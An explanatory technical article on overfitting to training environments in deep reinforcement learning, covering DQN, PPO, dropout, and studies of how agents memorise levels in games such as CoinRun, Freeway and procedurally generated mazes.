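# Overfitting to the training environment in deep reinforcement learning, and dropout as a remedy

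## What a deep reinforcement learning agent learns, and what overfitting means for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers have used this method to train agents that play video games and control simulated robots, and they now also use it to train language models.

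An agent can score highly because it has learned how the task works, or because it has learned only the particulars of the one environment it trained in, such as where the obstacles stand or which sequence of button presses happened to win. Researchers call the second case overfitting, and testing the agent in the same environment cannot detect it.

Dropout is a remedy for overfitting that comes from image and speech recognition. It sets a random subset of the network's internal signals to zero during training, which makes memorising harder. Applying it to agents takes some care because an agent, unlike an image classifier, generates its own training data by acting.

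### One game, and what the agent optimises

In Freeway, an Atari 2600 game, a chicken has to cross several lanes of traffic within a time limit. It earns a reward each time it reaches the top of the screen, then starts again from the bottom. In the default version, a collision knocks it back one lane. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used Freeway as one of four games in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, an early study of overfitting in deep reinforcement learning. The game is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms.

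The game is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, here the image on the screen, and picks an action, such as moving up or staying put. The environment then returns the next image and a reward, usually the change in the score. One still image shows where the cars are but not how fast they move. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore fed the network the last four frames together, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

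The rule by which the agent acts is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return from time $t$ adds up all later rewards and gives less weight to distant ones:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a successful crossing 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

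The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Strictly, an agent that sees only the screen faces a partially observable MDP, but researchers often call both MDPs.

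If the traffic repeats exactly in every game, a policy that has memorized when to press the button can earn the same return as one that responds to the cars, and this objective does not distinguish between them.

### Levels and the generalisation gap

We can tell the two policies apart only by changing the traffic. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such changes with a contextual MDP, a family of MDPs indexed by a variable $c$. Each value of $c$ is one level, such as one maze or one pattern of traffic. The environment draws a level at the start of each episode (one play of the game) and keeps it until the episode ends. Levels can differ in their layout, physics, rewards and look, and only the set of actions is the same in all of them. Often $c$ is just a random seed from which a program builds the level, which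 is called procedural generation.

The experimenter now picks a set of training levels $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test levels $C_{\text{test}}$. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games, the usual choice is 200 fixed seeds for training and the full range of seeds for testing. Write $J(\pi, C)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the environment draws its levels from $C$. The generalisation gap is

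$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

The test is zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no fine-tuning or adaptation on the test levels (*Explore-Go*, 2024). If the training and test levels are identical, the gap between training and test performance is zero by construction, however much the agent has memorised. Kirk and colleagues point out that much research used benchmarks of this kind, including Atari games and the MuJoCo simulated robots.

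The gap between training and test scores is easy to misread. A policy that acts at random scores equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. The test levels may happen to be easier than the training levels, which hides a failure to generalise. A method can also shrink the gap by making the agent worse on the training levels. Suppose an agent averages 9 points on training levels and 6 on new ones, and a change to its training lowers the first score to 6 and leaves the second unchanged. The gap falls from 3 to 0, but the agent is no better on new levels. Dropout is a form of regularisation, meaning any change to training meant to improve performance on unseen data. Regularisation often lowers training performance, so it can shrink the gap in this way. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods by test score first and using the gap as a supplementary figure, though they accept that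 a small gap is valuable in itself to someone who needs deployed performance to stay close to training performance.

How hard the test is depends on where the test levels come from. Fresh seeds from the generator that built the training levels give new arrangements of familiar things, much as held-out photographs do for an image classifier. Levels can also differ in kind. For example, a robot policy trained in simulation has to handle real friction and light, which no seed of the simulator would have produced. Success on fresh seeds is weak evidence that an agent can handle differences in kind. Freeway's built-in variants fall somewhere between. One of them adds buses, puts more vehicles in some lanes and speeds up all the traffic. Farebrother and colleagues regard such variants as small variations on a common theme, which is fair from a human player's point of view, but an agent trained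 only on the default version has no experience with buses.

The word "generalisation" also has an older meaning in this field, which can cause confusion. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) defines "base generalization" as generalisation to unseen states within a single MDP, given a limited number of interactions with it. An agent can generalise in this sense, coping with states it has never visited, and still fail when the level changes.

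### DQN: learning the value of each action

Two algorithms recur in the experiments on dropout. The first, DQN (deep Q-network), trains a network with weights $\theta$ to output an estimate $Q(s, a; \theta)$ for every action $a$ of the return the agent will get if it takes $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that during training it sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring.

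The estimates improve by a consistency check. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. DQN minimises the squared violation of that rule:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s, a; \theta)\right)^2\right].$$

Suppose the chicken steps up a lane and earns no reward yet. The network had estimated the value of that step at 0.70, and it estimates the value of the best next action at 0.80. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.99 \times 0.80 = 0.792$, so training raises the 0.70 estimate slightly.

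The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ that the algorithm draws at random from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames. Random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames and let the algorithm use each experience many times. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to a target network, a copy of the network that the algorithm updates less often. Without this copy, every change to the network's weights would also change the target it is trained to match. Farebrother and colleagues used a version with a target network, which the 2013 algorithm lacked.

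Dropout can therefore enter DQN at three points: when the agent picks an action, when the algorithm computes the target, and when it computes the prediction. None of these steps involves the probability with which the agent took the stored action. DQN learns from experience that much older versions of the network generated, and its loss is designed to allow this.

### PPO: adjusting the policy directly

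Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network that outputs action probabilities, and raises or lowers those probabilities directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular on-policy algorithms, which learn from data that the current policy has just collected. In each round, the agent plays for a while with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and the algorithm then makes several passes over that batch of experience.

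PPO determines which actions to encourage by estimating the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A learned value function estimates $V$. The simplest advantage estimate, which uses a single step, is $\hat{A}_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$.

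Several passes over the same batch can push the policy too far. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that collected the batch, the one with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$. PPO tracks how far the current policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from it with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and maximises the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

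The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is commonly set to 0.2. If an action's probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.35, the ratio is 1.4. With an advantage of $+2$, the unclipped term is 2.8 and the clipped term is 2.4. The objective uses the minimum, 2.4, so raising the probability further does not increase it. With an advantage of $-2$, the terms are $-2.8$ and $-2.4$. The minimum is now the unclipped term, $-2.8$, so lowering the action's probability still improves the objective.

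Schulman and colleagues compared variants of the objective with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $-0.39$ with no clipping or other penalty. The negative average was due largely to one task, on which the agent ended up worse than it began. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the clipped objective, in the same form, as the baseline it aims to replace.

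At the start of each update the weights have not changed, so the ratio is exactly 1, provided the network returns the same probabilities when given the same observation twice. Dropout breaks this assumption, which is why it can cause instability. Schulman and colleagues listed incompatibility with noisy architectures, such as those with dropout, as a drawback of TRPO, the algorithm PPO was meant to simplify.

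### Dropout, exactly

A layer of a neural network passes on a list of numbers, its activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, one for each unit. Dropout with rate $p$ draws for each unit an independent Bernoulli variable $m_i$, a coin flip that comes up 0 with probability $p$ and 1 with probability $1-p$. It then replaces each activation by

$$h_i' = \frac{m_i\, h_i}{1-p}.$$

The list $m = (m_1, \dots, m_n)$ is the dropout mask. Dividing by $1-p$ makes up for the dropped units, so the average of $h_i'$ over all masks is $(1-p) \cdot h_i/(1-p) = h_i$. At test time dropout is switched off, and the layer passes on $h_i$ without rescaling. The textbook chapter *Dropout* in *Dive into Deep Learning* and most current code use this convention. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, use $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit rather than dropping it, and shrink the weights at test time instead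 of rescaling during training. The two schemes are equivalent once the learning rate and starting weights are scaled to match.

Consider four units with activations 1.8, 0.9, 2.7 and 3.6, which feed one output through the weights 0.5, 1.0, −0.5 and 0.5. Without dropout the output is $0.9 + 0.9 - 1.35 + 1.8 = 2.25$. With $p = 0.1$, each surviving activation is divided by 0.9:

| Unit dropped | Probability of this mask | Activations passed on | Output |
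|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.656 | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| first | 0.073 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1.5 |
| second | 0.073 | 2, 0, 3, 4 | 1.5 |
| third | 0.073 | 2, 1, 0, 4 | 4.0 |
| fourth | 0.073 | 2, 1, 3, 0 | 0.5 |

The other eleven masks drop two or more units and together account for the remaining 5%. The output averages 2.25 over all sixteen masks, though no single mask produces that value. Even at this low dropout rate, the same input can give 0.5 on one pass and 4.0 on the next. A real layer has hundreds of units, so losing one usually matters less, but some noise remains.

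If a policy uses the output of a network with dropout, its action probabilities depend on the dropout mask $m$ as well as the observation. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, m)$. Plain dropout draws a new $m$ every time the network runs during training. This is harmless in image classification because the labels don't depend on the mask. But a reinforcement learning agent also acts during training, so the mask it acts under affects the data it learns from.

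### Why random deletion should help

Dropout was first proposed for supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) argued that a large network overfits because its units become tuned to one another. One unit corrects another's mistakes on the training examples, but these corrections fail on new examples. Dropout randomly removes units on each training pass, so no unit can rely on a few particular others, and each has to be useful in combination with many different sets of units. Srivastava and colleagues compared this to conspiracies, saying that ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than one that needs fifty people to play their parts, especially when conditions change after the rehearsal.

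Dropout clearly improved the classification of handwritten digits. Srivastava and colleagues got a test error of 1.62% with L2 regularisation alone (a penalty on the sum of squared weights) and 1.35% with a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights. Adding dropout to the cap lowered the error to 1.05%, which is about 30 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. The evidence for why dropout helped is weaker. Units trained with dropout picked out recognisable strokes and edges, while those trained without it looked like noise, which supports the claim that dropout breaks up co-adaptation. But the two networks in that comparison had similar test errors, so it doesn't establish that this is why the digit classifiers improved.

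Dropout can also be seen as a way of averaging many networks. A network with $n$ units that can each be present or absent contains $2^n$ smaller networks, all sharing weights, and each training pass updates one of them. Averaging the predictions of many different models usually works better than relying on one, and the full network at test time approximates that average in a single pass. Srivastava and colleagues checked the approximation by randomly sampling smaller networks and averaging their predictions directly. The average matched the full network's performance at about 50 samples, and more samples helped only slightly.

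Dropout made training take an estimated two to three times as long, because the updates are noisy. The benefit also depended on the amount of data. With 100 or 500 training digits, dropout gave no improvement, since the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise. With more data the gain grew, then declined once overfitting was no longer much of a problem. For an agent, the number of levels is arguably a closer counterpart to the number of digits than the number of frames is, since even a million frames can all come from one level.

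## The argument that a large state space makes overfitting unlikely

An image classifier can memorise its training pictures because it sees the same ones repeatedly. A reinforcement learning agent seems less prone to this, and a common argument is that it has little to memorise.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles, and earns a reward if it reaches the coin at the far right. The agent gathers its own data throughout training, so there is no fixed dataset to memorise. It should also rarely meet the same state twice. With seven actions available, 50 steps in a single level allow $7^{50}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{42}$, different action sequences. The agent also acts partly at random, which should make it stray from any route it has memorised. If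 all of this is right, a high score after millions of steps must come from skill.

The premises have some support. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) pointed out that an agent trained on one random seed always starts in the same state, but the number of states it can reach still grows exponentially with episode length. Cobbe and colleagues mention that earlier researchers used random actions as a theoretical safeguard against overfitting.

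The argument is partly right, because an agent that plays well in a huge state space must be generalising, if only within the levels it trained on. It has never visited most of the states, so it can't be looking each one up in a table.

### Deploying the agent where it trained

Some people accept that an agent may have memorised its training environment but argue that this doesn't matter if the agent will only ever run in that environment. For example, someone who wants the highest possible score in one fixed maze doesn't need a policy that also works in other mazes.

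*Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (2019) suggests that this view may be one reason researchers had largely neglected regularisation in deep reinforcement learning, since in most cases they were maximising the return on the same task the agent had trained on and so had no generalisation gap to close.

The defence is sound when the training and deployment environments are the same, but often they aren't. An agent that learned to trade on one month of prices will have to trade in a different month, and a robot's joints wear with use. The defence also doesn't justify citing a training score as evidence that the agent understands the task.

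The same 2019 study also tested agents in their own training environments, where many conventional regularisation methods still raised scores, sometimes significantly. Dropout helped only with off-policy algorithms, which, like DQN, can learn from experience that older policies collected. These gains don't prove that overfitting had been lowering the agents' scores, since regularisation might have helped in some other way, such as by making training more stable. Even so, they show that regularisation can be worth using when the environment doesn't change between training and testing.

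### Counting levels rather than frames

Frames from one level share the same walls, gaps and coin, so they give the agent much of the same information. The state-space argument does not account for this overlap, because it counts every new frame as new evidence.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which they meet when they interview many people in each of a few villages. With $m$ levels, $k$ frames from each, and a correlation $\rho$ between frames of the same level, the data are worth

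$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent frames for the purpose of estimating an average. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. Then 256 million frames spread evenly over 500 levels are worth about 5,000 independent ones, and training ten times as long would add almost nothing, because the formula levels off at $m/\rho$. Learning a policy is more complicated than estimating an average, but it runs into the same limit.

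The figures of 256 million and 500 come from CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of levels of different sizes, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps. With 500 levels, an agent spends an average of 512,000 steps on each, so it plays each level at least 512 times on average. The true number is higher because most episodes end early. Their agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million, one per episode, which gives an average of about 128 steps per episode. The last column of the table assumes that length throughout.

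| Training levels | Steps per level | Fewest possible episodes per level | Episodes per level at 128 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,560,000 | 2,560 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 512,000 | 512 | 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 64,000 | 64 | 500 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 16 | 125 |
| unlimited (about 2 million met) | 128 | 1 | 1 |

In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) also trained CoinRun agents for 256 million frames on 500 levels. They report that episodes averaged 45 to 50 frames, which would mean more than 10,000 episodes per level. Every episode on a given level opens on the same frame, and after the first few hundred visits, the new data are mostly variations on what the agent has already seen. Even with 16,000 levels, where the agent plays each one perhaps 125 times, Cobbe and colleagues still detected overfitting in the smaller of their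 two networks.

New data don't cancel the influence of old data either. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that agents tend to rely on their early interactions and ignore useful evidence that arrives later. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved its performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks. A very large state space can make the problem worse. Korkmaz points out that an agent can explore only part of such a space, which biases the values it learns.

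### One good path is enough

The figure of $10^{42}$ is the number of action sequences possible in a level, but an agent can get a high score by memorising just one that works.

Bertran and colleagues formalize this by treating each training level as an *instance*, a fixed function from action sequences to the resulting states, observations and rewards. Repeating the same actions on an instance always gives the same result, so an instance is a tree that branches at every action, with up to $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ paths for $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $T$ steps. They argue that these trees, rather than the frames or the episodes, correspond to the samples in supervised learning. Exploring a level further reveals more branches of its tree but doesn't add a new tree.

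Storing one winning path takes little memory. A path of 50 steps with seven possible actions per step takes about 140 bits, so 500 levels need about 70,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes. The agent also doesn't have to explore the tree for long, because training makes successful actions more likely. If a policy late in training gives its preferred action a probability of 0.95 at every step, it follows the same 50-step path exactly in $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, of its episodes. Over 4,000 episodes, that would be about 300 identical runs.

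A slot-machine example, adapted from one that Bertran and colleagues give, shows how much an agent can gain from memorising. There are ten levers. One pays out with probability 0.6 and the other nine with probability 0.2. Without memorising, the best policy is to always pull the good lever, which earns 0.6 per pull. If the random draws are fixed, so that the same sequence of pulls always brings the same payouts, the chance that at least one lever will pay on a given pull is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.8^9$, or about 0.95. An agent that has memorised which lever will pay can therefore earn about 0.95 per pull. But most of the levers it has memorised are bad ones that happened to pay, so with fresh random draws its earnings fall to about 0.31, about half of what it would earn by always pulling the good lever. Training still favours the memorised policy because it has the higher training score.

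Bertran and colleagues compare such policies to speedrunning, where a player who knows every upcoming hazard takes jumps that would be reckless on a first visit. Their CoinRun agents showed signs of this behavior. On the training levels, the agent trained on 500 levels reached the coin an average of 4.65 frames sooner than an agent trained on unlimited levels. On new levels, the difference shrank to 1.51 frames. The differences varied widely (standard deviations of 8 and 12 frames), so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

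The best experimental support for the state-space argument comes from random actions, which make a memorised path less reliable. Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, and in separate runs gave it a larger bonus for keeping its policy random. Either change improved play on unseen levels more than L2 regularisation, dropout, data augmentation or batch normalisation did. But their baseline agent already sampled its actions from its policy, with a small bonus for randomness, and still overfitted. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) likewise found in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that added randomness doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting, or even reveal it. A random step usually leaves the agent nearby in the same level, with the walls unchanged, so it can learn the detours too.

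### Larger observations carry more cues

To use a memorised path, the agent has to recognise which level it is in. Identifying one level out of 500 takes 9 bits of information. A CoinRun observation is an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, which is 98,304 bits at the usual 8 bits per value. Almost any detail can identify the level, and Bertran and colleagues give the examples of the background theme and of two enemies before the first platform, which occur in only one training level. An agent with a memory can also recognise a level by how the level responds to the first few moves. A larger observation space makes repeated states rarer, but it also gives the agent more accidental cues.

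Zhang, Ballas and Pineau ran experiments on two versions of Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When the agent received only the four numbers that describe the position and motion of the cart and pole, they saw no overfitting, even with few training seeds. When it received the screen image instead, it clearly overfitted. But the image version is also much harder to learn, which confounds the comparison. In their robustness tests, agents scored about 20 on the image version whether they had trained on 1 seed or 100, and between 90 and 146 on the four-number version.

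The other experiment tests the state-space argument more directly. The agent starts at the centre of a hidden picture of a handwritten digit, uncovers a patch with every move, and has to name the digit. Each picture produces many different states, depending on which patches the agent has uncovered. The agent overfitted more than a baseline that saw the whole picture, and there was still a gap with 10,000 training pictures. If having many states protected against overfitting, the agent should have generalised better than the baseline.

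However, Cobbe and colleagues tried smaller observations in a maze game and found similar levels of overfitting, so shrinking the observation doesn't reliably fix the problem. A few bits are enough to identify a level, and even a small image contains more than that.

### What the training levels leave undecided

Even if the agent could explore its training levels completely, it still wouldn't know how unseen levels work. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this uncertainty changes which policy is best.

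They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map over peeking. In new zoos it may misread the maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, it would have done better to peek, but training gave it no reason to prefer peeking.

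The map contains everything the robot needs, so the environment is fully observed. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observable problem, which they call the epistemic POMDP. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent could learn from its training levels, and let $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ be the probability, given that evidence, that the true environment is $M$. At the start of each episode, chance picks an environment $M$ from this distribution. The agent sees the states of $M$ but is never told which $M$ it is in. The expected test return of a policy $\pi$ is then

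$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

provided that the prior beliefs behind $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ are accurate. Ordinary training finds a policy that is optimal for a single $M$, the one made up of the training levels.

A guessing game illustrates the harm this does. The agent sees a picture of a garment and names it. It loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. Suppose the training evidence makes a new picture 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat.

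- An agent that always answers "shirt" loses 20 points whenever the garment is a coat, which is an average loss of 4.
- An agent that remembers its guesses can try "shirt" and then "coat". It loses one point in a fifth of cases, an average of 0.2.
- An agent without a memory does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which means "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third. Its average loss is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.8$.

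If the game ended after one guess, as in ordinary image classification, "shirt" would be the right answer and there would be nothing more to learn. Overconfidence is harmful here because the agent has to keep acting after a mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with DQN on 10,000 pictures of clothing. Before training, they filled the replay buffer with every possible action on every training picture, so the agent had complete data about its training environment. It learned to give one fixed answer per picture, and on unfamiliar pictures it repeated its mistakes until time ran out. Two variants did better on the test pictures, one that guessed at random after a first error and one that worked by elimination, although all three agents performed equally well in training. The agent's first guess on a training picture is right, so it never needs a second one, and more data from those pictures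 wouldn't have changed that.

A policy that is optimal in most of the possible environments can still do badly on average. Suppose one action earns 1 point per step in an environment that is 90% likely and loses 20 points per step in another that is 10% likely, while doing nothing earns 0 in both. Always taking the action is optimal in the more likely environment, but it averages $-1.1$ points per step across the two. Flipping a coin between acting and doing nothing averages $-0.55$.

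This analysis also explains why random actions help only sometimes. The best memoryless policy acts randomly only where the agent is unsure, for instance in an unfamiliar corner of a maze. Generic methods add randomness regardless of what the agent knows, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that this fails badly in some environments. They also suggest that methods that add noise to the states, the actions or the inner layers of the network may generalise well because the noise creates partial observability. Both this suggestion and the warning about randomness that ignores what the agent knows could plausibly apply to dropout.

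Ghosh and colleagues used the theory to design an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. With the usual 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. They chose games where earlier work had found large generalisation gaps, so the advantage may be smaller in other games. When they cut the training set for the Maze game to 50 levels, PPO's score on unseen mazes fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy.

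### A bound that depends on the number of levels

Bertran and colleagues approach the question from statistics. If someone fixes a policy in advance, its average score on a random set of levels is an unbiased estimate of its score on all levels. Training spoils the estimate because it selects the policy for its score on those very levels. How far off the estimate can be depends on how much the policy has absorbed from them:

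$$\mathbb{E}\left|V^I_\pi - V_\pi\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\,\mathrm{MI}(I, \pi)}.$$

Here $V^I_\pi$ is the policy's expected return on the training set $I$, $V_\pi$ is its expected return over all levels, and $|I|$ is the number of training levels. The constant $C$ is chosen so that returns stay between $-C/2$ and $C/2$. The mutual information between the training set and the policy, $\mathrm{MI}(I, \pi)$, measures how much can be inferred about the training levels from the policy. It is zero if the policy is independent of which levels were in the training set. The formula contains neither the number of frames nor the number of possible states.

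The bound gives a weak numerical guarantee. CoinRun returns in these experiments run from 0 to 10, so $C$ is 20. If the policy retains one bit about each of 500 levels, the bound is about 24 points, which exceeds the full 10-point range of returns. The bound is more useful as a guide to what could help, which is adding levels or making the policy retain less about each one. Regularisation aims to make the policy retain less.

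### When every episode brings a new level

The state-space argument holds if the environment generates a new level for every episode. Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent this way, using $2^{32}$ possible seeds, so it almost never saw the same level twice. They note that such an agent cannot overfit to any subset of levels, since each episode tests it on something new. Bertran and colleagues' agent trained on unlimited levels scored 9.14 on training levels and 9.05 on test levels, while their unregularised agent trained on 500 levels scored 9.74 and 7.47. The agent with unlimited levels had a slightly lower training score, as one would expect if the other agent owed part of its score to memorised details.

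An agent doesn't always need an unlimited supply of training seeds to generalize. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. The state consists of 23 continuous numbers, so the state space is infinite however many seeds the agent trains on. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau varied only the number of training seeds and tested each agent on 100 others. The average test score, where higher is better, was $-101$ with one training seed, $-75$ with two, $-53$ with five and $-50$ with a hundred, so five box positions were nearly enough. They then added one variable by putting five boxes in each scene and telling the agent which one to hit. The agent still overfitted after training on 100 seeds.

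## How agents memorise a fixed environment

An agent can overfit to its training levels in two ways. It can learn a sequence of actions that works on a level it knows. It can also tie its actions to an incidental feature, such as a background or a score display, that identifies the level or the current point in it.

### Replaying a known sequence

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. In the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, the software most researchers use to run the console's games, every game began in the same state, and the same sequence of button presses always had the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this predictability.

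The Brute keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and the rewards that followed. It replays the best sequence so far and occasionally inserts a random action. If the random action leads to a higher score, it becomes part of the new best sequence.

After 50 million frames, the Brute had higher average scores than DQN in Asterix (6,909 against 3,501) and Space Invaders (1,432 against 673). It did far worse in Freeway, with 1.1 crossings against DQN's 32.2, probably because the chicken has to take many steps before it earns a point and random detours seldom take it that far. In an earlier comparison with a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

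Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a remedy. At each time step, with some probability, usually 0.25, the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing its new one. If a memorised sequence switches between actions 20 times, the chance that every switch happens on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. The Brute fails with sticky actions. But a neural network picks each action from the current screen, so even if it has memorised the level, it can recover from a repeated action that would make the Brute fail.

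### Mazes with random rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested what neural networks can memorise by training agents on between 10 and 10,000 levels. Each level was a maze containing five objects. Two were worth 1 point each, two subtracted 1 point each, and the last was worth 0.1 and ended the episode, so the best possible score was 2.1. An agent that didn't reach the last object within 200 steps lost a point. Throughout training, a separate copy of the agent played unseen levels without learning from them.

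They then repeated the experiment with random rewards. In each training level, every object's reward changed sign with probability 0.5. The level's seed determined the signs, so a diamond might always add a point in one level and always subtract a point in another. An object's appearance no longer predicted its value, so an agent could score well only by remembering the individual levels. The unseen levels kept the normal rewards.

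The table gives average scores for the simplest mazes, which are empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares. The networks are convolutional, the standard type for images.

| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, unseen levels | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
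| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, every agent had a perfect training score, including the one that had learned almost nothing useful for new mazes. With random rewards, agents still memorised 1,000 levels nearly perfectly. This is a modest amount to memorise, since 1,000 levels with five objects each contain at most 5,000 random signs. At 10,000 levels the training score fell to 1.2, though larger convolutional networks reached 1.6.

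The random-reward test measures how much a network can memorise when it has no alternative, rather than how much it memorises in an ordinary game, where learning the rules may be easier. The same kind of network generalised almost perfectly after training on 1,000 normal mazes.

Convolutional networks also generalised better than fully connected ones, scoring 2.0 against 1.6 on unseen levels after training on 1,000 normal mazes. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image instead of using separate weights for every position, so what it learns about a diamond in one corner carries over to diamonds elsewhere. This suits a game in which an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

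### Why random starts and sticky actions miss it

Researchers have used random starts and sticky actions both to prevent overfitting during training and to detect it afterwards. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tried both uses. For random starts, they kept a maze's walls and objects in place but changed where the agent began.

Training with random starts slightly raised scores on unseen levels, but agents could still learn the random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions gave similar results, both alone and combined with random starts. To test whether added noise could detect overfitting, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents without it, then added it when testing them on their training levels. Agents that failed on unseen levels still scored well on this test.

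An agent trained on only 10 mazes with internal walls wandered around its starting corner in an unseen maze until time ran out. In a training maze with sticky actions, it sometimes ended up a square away from where it was heading, but it corrected itself and collected everything. It had probably visited the neighbouring squares during training, because its own policy was partly random. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table, meaning that the agent has memorised the area around its route as well as the route.

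The agent succeeded even with a stickiness of 0.99. In this version of sticky actions, the environment repeats the action the agent chose one step earlier, whether or not that action was carried out. A stickiness of 0.99 therefore amounts to a one-step delay, which matters little in a maze. Repeating the last action carried out is much harsher. At 0.99 it made every agent fail, including those that generalised well, so neither version separated good agents from overfitted ones.

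Random starts are a better test in these mazes. When the same agent started in a distant corner of a training maze, it got stuck there for all 200 steps. But another agent, trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards, had learned both how to navigate and which objects gave rewards in each maze. It could reach those objects from a new starting point, so random starts didn't reveal its memorisation. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues hand-picked these episodes as representative examples, so the episodes illustrate the average scores but aren't independent evidence.

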